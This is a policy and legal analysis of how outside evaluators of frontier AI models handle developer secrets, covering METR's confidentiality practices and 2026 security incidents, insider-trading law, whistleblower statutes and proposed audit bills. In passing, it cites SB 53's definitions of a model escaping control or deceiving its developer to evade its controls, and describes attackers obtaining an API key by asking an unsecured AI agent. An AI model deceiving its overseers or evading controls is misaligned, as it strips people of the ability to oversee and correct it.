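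OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers around the start of October 2026, saying they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety group (Washenko, *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, 2026). The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

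These cases weaken the claim that outside review is the main way secrets escape. A developer that refuses reviewers for fear of leaks already takes a similar risk with every researcher it hires. The cases do not prove that employees are less trustworthy than reviewers, because developers have far more employees than reviewers, and the employees know far more secrets.

### METR's precautions and its two security incidents

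METR designed its confidentiality rules mainly to prevent slips in conversation and in its computer systems. Its six confidentiality levels appear as prefixes on documents and chat channels, so staff do not have to remember how sensitive something is. Staff cannot share a document outside METR unless they have explicitly marked it for sharing. For each evaluation of a non-public model, METR makes a secret copy of its code for the people involved, and only they can generate or read the model's outputs. Staff use a codename for both the model and its developer, which they call, for example, "playful-panda lab".

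The policy also lists mistakes that are easy to make, such as putting a sensitive meeting title on a room-booking display or holding a private discussion behind a thin wall. Staff report lapses in a dedicated channel, and METR logs and reviews every slip and near-miss. A log like this works only if people admit their mistakes. Classification law makes that harder, because an official who reports her own gross negligence may be confessing to a crime.

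These rules did not prevent two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole an API key, a password that lets a program use a developer's models. METR (2026) explained that a researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app largely written by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check. The attackers found the site and asked an agent for the key. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 in credits on publicly available models.

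METR was slow to notice because it often runs very large experiments and was used to odd error messages. The developer had also given it free credits, which might make a reviewer feel indebted. These credits made the theft harder to spot, because there was no bill to alert anyone and no way to set a spending limit. But separating access limited the damage, since neither the researcher nor the key had access to secret models.

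That separation failed in the second incident. In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. The attackers probed its public systems with AI agents and tried to trick staff into revealing their passwords. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database should have contained only data from non-sensitive models, but METR had mistakenly put some sensitive model data in it. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it for a reward.

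The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or seen any private data. METR had shut down most of its public services after the tip-off, then put the faulty one back online a few days later without noticing the problem. It called both incidents near-misses. It has since moved its public services to a separate system, hired a security lead and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

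METR deserves credit for publishing such an unflattering account, although it first showed the text to several AI companies and made minor wording changes. Both incidents combined a mistake with an attempted theft, and neither an NDA nor the threat of prison would have prevented them. A government would have banned sensitive work on a personal server, but it could not easily have hired METR's researchers or let them work as quickly.

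### The RUSI task force's advice

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, hosted a task force on giving outsiders secure access to frontier models. Google supported the project. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It found no shared international standard, so developers and reviewers still negotiate access case by case.

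The paper rates seven types of access against risks such as model theft and stolen passwords. It rates the ability to change a model's internal parameters as the most dangerous, and asking a model questions and seeing evaluation results as the least risky overall. However, it gives evaluation results a high rating for accidental exposure, which matters because even reviewers with limited access produce and store them. The ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and many of the paper's real examples do not involve reviewers.

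Hurel and colleagues recommend checking a reviewer's security before granting access, screening its staff, logging their sessions and making their passwords expire automatically. They also recommend contracts that require reviewers to destroy data afterwards, report any breach and tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a set number of hours. The developer would be responsible for the technical controls, and both sides for the contract terms. Automatic password expiry might have shortened the three-week theft from METR.

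Some of these controls could reduce reviewers' independence. A session log that helps catch a leaker also shows the developer which safeguard a reviewer is testing, perhaps weeks before the reviewer reaches a conclusion. If the developer does the screening, it also influences who may review it. A third party could hold the logs and do the screening, but someone would have to pay for it, and both the developer and the reviewers would have to trust it.

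### Trading on a developer's secrets

A reviewer can also misuse a secret without revealing it, by using it to trade shares. METR's team was measuring the pace of Anthropic's research while the company prepared to sell shares to the public. A finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast could affect the share price. Google and Meta were already publicly traded when METR examined their internal models in spring 2026.

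US securities law forbids trading on material non-public information in breach of a duty of trust. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a lawyer who bought shares in a company that his firm's client planned to take over. He owed no duty to that company, but he had misused the client's secret. Under the US regulator's rules, agreeing to keep information confidential can create the necessary duty, so an NDA may restrict a reviewer's trading even if it does not mention shares. In 2009, a federal judge doubted that a promise of secrecy was enough without a promise not to trade, so a careful developer would ask for both.

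The ban on insider trading also covers private shares sold before a listing, and it may extend to other companies' shares. In 2024 a California jury found a drug company employee liable for buying options in a similar company after he learned that his employer was about to be taken over. A reviewer who discovered that Anthropic had fallen behind its competitors might face the same claim if she bought shares in Google's parent company. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should not own its equity would not cover that purchase.

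Wilful insider trading carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for stealing a trade secret. Passing inside information to a friend who trades on it can also be a crime. Before publishing a report, METR would have to be particularly careful about briefing a donor who owned shares in a developer.

A reviewer who publishes a danger finding, and neither trades on it nor tips anyone off, has probably not broken insider-trading rules, though she may still have broken her NDA. In 1973 Ronald Secrist, a former officer of Equity Funding, told the analyst Raymond Dirks about a huge fraud at the company, and some of Dirks's clients sold their shares before the news came out. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Dirks had not broken the insider-trading rules, because Secrist had wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing from the tip.

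Overseers have a similar duty not to trade on what they learn, since state secrets can move share prices too. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that members of Congress and their staff may not trade on non-public information from their work.

METR's policy also warns staff about forecasting on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. People on these markets bet on events such as a model's release date, and a confident forecast from someone at METR may reveal what she knows to other traders, even if the bet makes no money.

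## Lawful ways to reveal wrongdoing under each kind of secrecy

Ronald Secrist exposed a fraud, and most whistleblower laws are meant for people like him, who report lawbreaking. A person who reviews AI models is more likely to find something dangerous but legal.

In one version of the earlier example, a reviewer who works for a nonprofit finds that an unreleased model could help a novice produce a biological weapon. The developer pays neither her nor her employer. It has broken no law that she knows of, but it disputes her method and will not publish the result. Whether she can safely warn anyone depends on whether a whistleblower law protects outsiders and covers dangers that involve no lawbreaking.

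Legislators have begun to write such laws specifically for AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Senate, would apply nationwide. The table lists them alongside older laws.

| Law | Protects an outside reviewer? | Covers lawful danger? | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
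| US intelligence whistleblower laws | Agency and contractor staff only | Yes | Inspectors general, agency heads, intelligence committees |
| UK Official Secrets Act 1989 | No public interest defence for anyone | No | Authorised recipients |
| US trade-secret immunity, 18 USC 1833(b) | Yes | No | US officials, a lawyer |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes | Only if securities law may be involved | SEC staff |
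| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, above a high threshold | Attorney General, federal authorities, some colleagues |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Only the developer's individual contractors | Yes | Public bodies, supervisors |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Only against whoever pays her | Yes | Regulators, Congress, employer |
| EU Trade Secrets Directive, Article 5 | Yes | Possibly, as free expression | Anyone, including the press |
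| EU Whistleblower Directive | Probably | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules | Authorities, sometimes the public |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Only against her own employer | Yes | Employer, regulators, sometimes the press |

### If the result were classified

Suppose the model belonged to an American intelligence agency, and the evaluator worked for the agency or one of its contractors. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 would let her report an "urgent concern" to Congress through the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the evaluator can approach the committees herself, but she must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

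An urgent concern can be a serious problem or deficiency in an intelligence activity as well as a violation of law, so her finding could qualify. But the definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so an agency that had considered the danger and accepted it could say that hers was only a policy disagreement.

The route has publicly failed at least once. In August 2019 an intelligence officer used it to report President Trump's phone call with the President of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from the committees after the Justice Department advised that it did not concern an intelligence activity. The committees learned that the complaint existed from the inspector general, whom Trump dismissed the following April. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority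 to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

The 1998 Act did not ban reprisals, but a later law, section 3234 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, forbids agencies to punish staff for lawful disclosures to recipients such as a supervisor, an inspector general or the intelligence committees. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if no one has broken a law. Contractors' staff have had this protection only since 2018, so Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor, did not have it. The President is responsible for enforcing the law, and the evaluator has no right to sue under it.

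Section 3234 covers an inspector general's investigators because they are agency staff, but it does not cover congressional committee staff, who depend on the legislators they work for.

### Shayler and the missing British defence

A British official with the same finding could report it within the government, but she could go to prison for giving it to a newspaper. In 1997, David Shayler passed MI5 documents to the *Mail on Sunday* and accused the agency of incompetence. He wanted to argue at his trial that he had acted in the public interest.

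In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the Official Secrets Act 1989 gave Shayler no defence that his disclosures were in the public interest. It also held that the Act was compatible with the right to freedom of expression, mainly because Shayler had other options. He could have taken his concerns to the police, the Attorney General, ministers or a counsellor for intelligence staff. He could also have asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. A jury convicted him, and he received a six-month sentence.

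The Lords' reasoning depends on these channels working. An official who believed that ministers had knowingly accepted a danger would have to ask the same government for permission to reveal it. She would also need permission to show the classified material to her own lawyer.

The Lords did not decide whether a defendant could plead necessity, the defence that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, planned to use that defence after leaking an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegates before the Iraq war. Prosecutors dropped the case in February 2004, so no court ruled on her defence.

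In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended adding a public interest defence to the 1989 Act. A defendant would have to prove that it was in the public interest for the recipient to have the information and for her to disclose it in the way she did. A jury might accept that the public should know about a dangerous model but still convict someone who had posted the instructions for a weapon online. The Commission also proposed an independent commissioner to whom officials could take concerns for investigation before going to the press. Parliament replaced older secrecy laws with the National Security Act 2023 but did not add the defence to the 1989 Act.

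### OpenAI's exit agreements

A dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements strongly influenced the newer AI laws. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign although nearly $2 million was at stake. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from their promises.

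In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. In July a group of whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to investigate OpenAI's agreements, and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the company about the agreements soon after.

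Both SB 53 and Grassley's bill respond to these complaints by limiting what a contract can forbid. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, gave the chilling effect of severance agreements and NDAs as a reason for the bill. This history may also explain why the laws fit outside reviewers so poorly. Employment law can restore the job and shares that Kokotajlo could lose, but a nonprofit reviewer has neither at the developer and fears losing access instead.

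### American immunity for reports of lawbreaking

The immunity in section 1833(b) of Title 18 protects any individual, so it covers the nonprofit's reviewer as well as an employee. She cannot be liable under American trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosure to an official at Britain's AI Security Institute. The section also does not mention breach of contract, so a developer might still sue over information that is confidential but not a trade secret.

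The requirement of a suspected violation excludes many dangerous results, but the reviewer should still talk to a lawyer, who may know of a law she has not considered. For example, SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer had announced that its models gave novices no real help with biological weapons, and kept saying so after seeing her result, she would have grounds to suspect a violation. She could then take the result to California's Attorney General in confidence.

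A developer that had said nothing about the risk would be less exposed to such a report before releasing a new model than after. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. Leaving out an assessment with an alarming conclusion could break that rule, although the developer might argue that the reviewer's test was not part of its formal assessment.

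SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to impede an individual from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. The rule doesn't only protect employees. In January 2024 JPMorgan agreed to pay $18 million because it had asked some clients to sign agreements that prevented them from contacting the SEC on their own initiative. The SEC has also fined privately held companies under the rule, so a developer does not have to be listed on a stock exchange for it to apply.

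If a developer preparing to sell shares had told investors that its models were safe, hiding a finding of danger could violate securities law. The reviewer could explain this to the SEC without fear that the developer would enforce her NDA. But the SEC protects investors, and it might conclude that the finding was immaterial to the share price, even if it was alarming for everyone else.

### SB 53 and the neighbouring desk

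SB 53 goes further than section 1833(b) because it protects some warnings about dangers that break no law. A developer may not use contracts or punishment to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. She can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her managers or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update her monthly on what they have done about her report.

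The Act defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, points out that this definition would exclude a cyberattack that a person directed a model to carry out, however large. It would also exclude hundreds of deaths that occurred in separate incidents.

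The biological weapon finding would probably pass this test, but the reviewer is not a covered employee, because the term includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a member of the developer's safety team and an embedded evaluator read the same test result, the employee can take it to the Attorney General and the developer cannot lawfully dismiss her for it, but the evaluator has no such protection. LawAI notes that the Act covers neither contractors nor evaluation providers, although developers often rely on them for safety work.

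The legislature considered a broader rule that, according to an earlier California Assembly analysis, protected contractors as well as employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

The rules on proof strongly protect employees who do qualify, which matters because an employer can nearly always offer another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. Under SB 53, an employee has to show only that her protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and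 convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer that breaks the Act's transparency rules. The employee's own lawsuit could cost the company more than the retaliation fine. LawAI also notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a reported danger doesn't involve a violation of the law, so a protected warning might not lead to any action.

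Members of the public, including the reviewer, can report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but most kinds of incident count only if harm has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A dangerous ability found in a test does not count as an incident. The Act also gives outsiders who use this channel no immunity from an NDA.

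New York protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of victims. The law also covers individual contractors hired by a business, but it protects a nonprofit's employee only against retaliation by the nonprofit. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers "and others with information" to report unsafe practices confidentially, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). An outside reviewer can therefore report to the attorney general anonymously, but the invitation does not release her from her contract.

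### The stalled federal bill

Grassley's bill would drop California's threshold and cover any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model. Federal employees have worked under a similar standard for decades, so courts would have precedents to follow. A whistleblower could go to a regulator or any member of Congress. If her employer punished her, she could win back her job and twice her lost pay, and no contract could waive those rights.

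The bill covers independent contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for her work. The developer does not pay the nonprofit's reviewer, so the bill would not stop the developer from ending her access. Accenture's evaluators would have much the same problem, because Accenture pays their salaries even when Anthropic pays Accenture. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 as a volunteer, would have had no employer under this definition.

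The bill would still help reviewers a little. If a developer asked a nonprofit to dismiss an employee who had spoken to Congress, the nonprofit would break the law by agreeing.

Congress has done little with the bill since its introduction in May 2025. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action after the bill was referred to a Senate committee the day it was introduced. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had written to the committee's chair in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

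The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate's version did not reach the floor. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, reported in September that the Senate might negotiate with the House using just its committee's text. In that case, the whistleblower amendment would survive only if the negotiators added it. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the original bill in October, and Congress had not finished the defence bill by early December.

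The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, also contains whistleblower protections. However, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan to override state AI laws for three years. Depending on the final wording, employees in California could lose SB 53's protections and receive federal ones instead.

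### Europe's wider protection

European law offers an outside reviewer the most promising protection. But if nobody has done anything wrong, her defence under Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive would rest on freedom of expression, and she could not be sure how a court would apply that defence.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including volunteers, the self-employed and the staff of contractors and suppliers. This list is not exhaustive, so the directive probably also protects an employee of an unpaid nonprofit.

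The Directive covers both breaches of EU law and acts that defeat the purpose of the rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Once the developer had put its model on the European market, ignoring a credible finding about biological weapons could breach that duty. This might therefore be reportable under the Directive even if it looks lawful in California.

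The reviewer could report to the European AI Office, which enforces these rules. She could go public if the authorities took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She could also go public immediately if she reasonably believed the breach might pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public. The developer could not hold her liable for breaking her NDA if she reasonably thought the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

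The Directive also covers lost access, which the American laws do not. It bans retaliation against organisations connected with a whistleblower through her work, and it lists early cancellation of a contract as an example of retaliation. A developer that shut out a nonprofit because one of the nonprofit's staff had reported it to the AI Office might be breaking the law. But an American nonprofit would have to persuade a court that European law protected a reviewer in Berkeley who had signed a contract under Californian law.

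The United Kingdom's whistleblower law, in the Employment Rights Act 1996, covers disclosures about danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. In serious cases it can protect a disclosure to the press. But it protects a worker against her own employer, and it cancels only gagging clauses in her agreements with that employer, so an NDA between a British nonprofit and a developer would remain in force. The Act's whistleblower protections also exclude staff of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and disclosures that break the Official Secrets Act.

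### Warning officials and warning the public

The commercial reviewer has more freedom than an intelligence official to tell the public. In Europe she may have a legal defence. In the United States she would risk having to pay damages and losing her organisation's access, but probably not prison. An official who gave a newspaper the same finding from a classified programme could face ten years in prison.

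The American official can confidentially report a danger to an inspector general or the intelligence committees even if no one has broken the law, and a statute forbids her agency to punish her for doing so. The nonprofit's reviewer has no equivalent right. If her lawyer cannot find a law that the developer may have broken, she could breach her NDA just by describing the result to a government scientist. This restriction seems to serve no purpose, since a scientist who kept the result confidential would not help the developer's competitors.

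For now, the reviewer's best option in California may be to show her result to the developer's safety team. Her NDA normally allows this, and the team's members are probably covered employees under SB 53. One of them could then take the result to the Attorney General, if they were willing to risk their career over someone else's finding.

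## Statutes and contract terms that could replace developer consent

That employee would not have to take the risk if a public authority already had a right to see the result, as one does in Europe. California's SB 53 and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mostly limit what developers can hide. A U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give licensed auditors a right of access. Banking and nuclear law are older models. The table compares them all with a stronger version of today's contracts.

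| Option | Owner of the secret | Who can compel access | Who decides on publication | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developer | State officials get summaries, but the full text only by investigating | Developer, on listed grounds | Fine of up to $1 million per violation (up to $3 million for repeats in New York) |
| EU AI Act | Developer | European Commission | Developer for its own reports, Commission for its findings | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
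| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer | Licensed auditors and federal officials | Developer, subject to official review | Fine of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| US agency files | Developer | Depends on other laws | Agency | Up to a year in prison for an official who leaks |
| Bank supervision | Bank owns its records, regulator owns the examination report | Regulator | Regulator | Up to five years in prison for obstruction, ten for misusing the report |
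| Restricted data (nuclear) | Government controls it, whoever created it | Government | Government | Ten years to life in the worst cases |
| Stronger contract | Developer | Reviewer, by suing | Reviewer, subject to an arbiter | Damages or a court order |

### State rules on redaction

When a frontier developer publishes the safety documents that *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires, it may redact only what is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

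These grounds are narrower than "any non-public information", which Anthropic could remove from METR's November reviews. A developer cannot lawfully cut a passage from one of these documents just because it is embarrassing. But much is still open to dispute under the trade-secret ground, because the legal definition is broad.

The rule covers only what a developer publishes to comply with SB 53, mainly its safety framework and a transparency report for each new model. METR's assessment of Anthropic was neither, so the rule would not have prevented any of the cuts to it. The transparency report also need only summarize the developer's risk assessments. Leaving an awkward detail out of a summary is not a redaction, so the developer does not have to justify it unless the omission makes the summary misleading.

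No state official automatically receives the unredacted text. The five-year rule preserves it, but California's Attorney General would have to obtain it through an investigation or lawsuit. Large developers do send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The public cannot request these summaries under the state's public records law. The Act lets officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature but does not mention the summaries, so a Californian legislator in Liam Byrne's position might not do much better than he did.

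New York's RAISE Act copies the redaction rule almost word for word. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Reports on incidents and internal use will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers and is used to handling confidential files. Developers will pay the office's costs.

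The new office can also write rules, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that these may include "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could perhaps require developers to publish outside reviewers' reports on the same terms as their own, though a developer would probably challenge such a rule in court.

A duty to justify redactions achieves little if developers can satisfy it with stock phrases. For decades, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has required American agencies to cite legal grounds for withholding records. Foster (2026), in *The Agency Obligation to Explain Redactions*, finds that they routinely give conclusory, boilerplate reasons. He thinks an explanation should let a reasonable requester evaluate the agency's claim. A developer could write "trade secret" beside every gap, much as Anthropic gave Byrne one reason for all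 its cuts. California's Attorney General could sue over an inadequate description, but a $1 million fine would not deter a company with billions in revenue.

### Europe's power to inspect

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. The Commission can also evaluate the model itself and request access to the source code if the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this work, so an organisation like METR could examine a model on the Commission's authority, and the developer could not choose a more sympathetic evaluator instead.

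The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, so by December there had been little time to see how it would use that power. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover, a much larger penalty than any in SB 53. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

Article 78 of the Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the law, which would include the appointed experts. They must protect trade secrets, source code, public security and the integrity of investigations. The duty has an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, such as revealing misconduct in the public interest. Article 78 sets no prison term, so the punishment for a leak depends on staff rules and national law.

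Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for a document it holds. The Commission may refuse to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A finding that a model was dangerous would fit that exception. But European courts have let the Commission presume that whole categories of investigation files are confidential, and it would probably claim the same presumption for files from AI investigations.

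The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, commits signatories to having independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts. Signatories also agree to give the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused.

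This last condition is a weakness, because the developer usually writes the confidentiality duties. The AI Office can still demand the report under the Act, but it has to know that the report exists. The public gets even less, because signatories publish summaries of their safety documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

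### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The FRONTIER Act would go further than any of the state laws in controlling redactions. It would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor could demand unredacted records and interviews with staff. The developer could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The auditor's report would have to describe any material limit on access.

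The auditor would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report before the government read it. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could remove only what was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risk, public safety, national security or personal privacy, and would have to describe and justify each cut.

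If the Attorney General, a participating state attorney general or the Under Secretary thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would have to review it within 30 days and could read the full report to do so. Publishing a report with forbidden redactions would seem to violate the Act, which allows fines of up to $1 million a day. But neither the auditor, who knows best what the missing text contains, nor a newspaper could request a review. The Under Secretary would also be a political appointee, who might not want to quarrel with a company the administration favoured.

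If the Act had been in force in October 2026, with METR as a licensed auditor and the pace of AI research within the scope of its report, the Commerce Department would have read the full assessment when Anthropic did. The public version would probably still have omitted most of the evidence about how Anthropic was accelerating its research, because much of it could count as trade secrets. Anthropic would have had more trouble justifying a cut to a sentence that only expressed doubt about whether the company had reached its own threshold.

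Under the bill, the public could not obtain the full reports through FOIA, but FOIA's exemptions do not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress. A committee could therefore ask the Commerce Department for the information that Byrne had to request from the company.

The bill is far from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that six House members introduced it on 23 July and that the House referred it to two committees the same day. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December.

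Anthropic has been circulating a weaker alternative. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks to it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

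The pollution audits in Gujarat support Bullock's prediction, since auditors whom the factories chose and paid reported false figures. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers choose and pay their auditors, but an auditor could lose its licence for missing a serious problem. Hashim does prefer Anthropic's draft in some respects, including its treatment of the risks from automated AI research, the subject of METR's redacted assessment.

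Either bill would override much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as targets of the FRONTIER Act's limits on state regulation. On redactions, the public would gain from replacing the state laws with the FRONTIER Act, because the federal rule is similar and a federal official would receive the full text. Anthropic's draft would less clearly benefit the public. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise the draft after a backlash from safety advocates.

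### Company secrets in government files

Two older laws govern what happens once a US agency holds a developer's secret, whether the agency demanded the information or the developer volunteered it. One of them, section 1905 of Title 18, known as the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. A convicted employee faces up to a year in prison and loses her job. The law covers staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) who test unreleased models, but not state officials in California or New York, who have their own rules.

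Section 1905 of Title 18, the Trade Secrets Act, forbids federal employees to disclose a developer's confidential information unless the law authorises it. Congress could therefore order agencies to publish particular findings, such as a model's failure to meet a safety standard, without changing the section. The Supreme Court held in Chrysler Corp. v. Brown (1979) that companies cannot sue under section 1905, but a developer can still ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its information unlawfully.

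The other law is FOIA, which lets anyone request an agency's records. Its Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. For decades, if a company had been required to submit information, most courts let the agency withhold it only if release would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

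The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each participating shop took in food stamps. A grocers' trade association fought the release. The Court ruled, six to three, that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. It did not decide whether the promise is necessary. Justice Breyer, partly dissenting, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

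A frontier developer can easily meet the majority's test, because it keeps nearly everything private and would ask for a promise of confidentiality before sharing anything. Exemption 4 could then cover an embarrassing safety record that SB 53 would not let the developer redact. A 2016 law, however, requires agencies to release information unless they can foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Courts have disagreed about whether this requirement restores something like the old test.

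Exemption 4 applies less clearly to the government's own work. If CAISI tests a model and finds that it can help a novice build a weapon, CAISI produced that result rather than obtaining it from the developer. But another statute lets an agency withhold results for up to five years if they come from a cooperative research agreement with a company and would have been confidential had the company produced them. Whether the public can see a result may therefore depend more on the terms of CAISI's access than on who ran the test.

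### Bank examiners

Federal examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and corruptly obstructing them is punishable by up to five years in prison. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to these examiners. But unlike bank examiners, whose reports belong to the regulator, METR and Apollo Research can publish reports under their own names.

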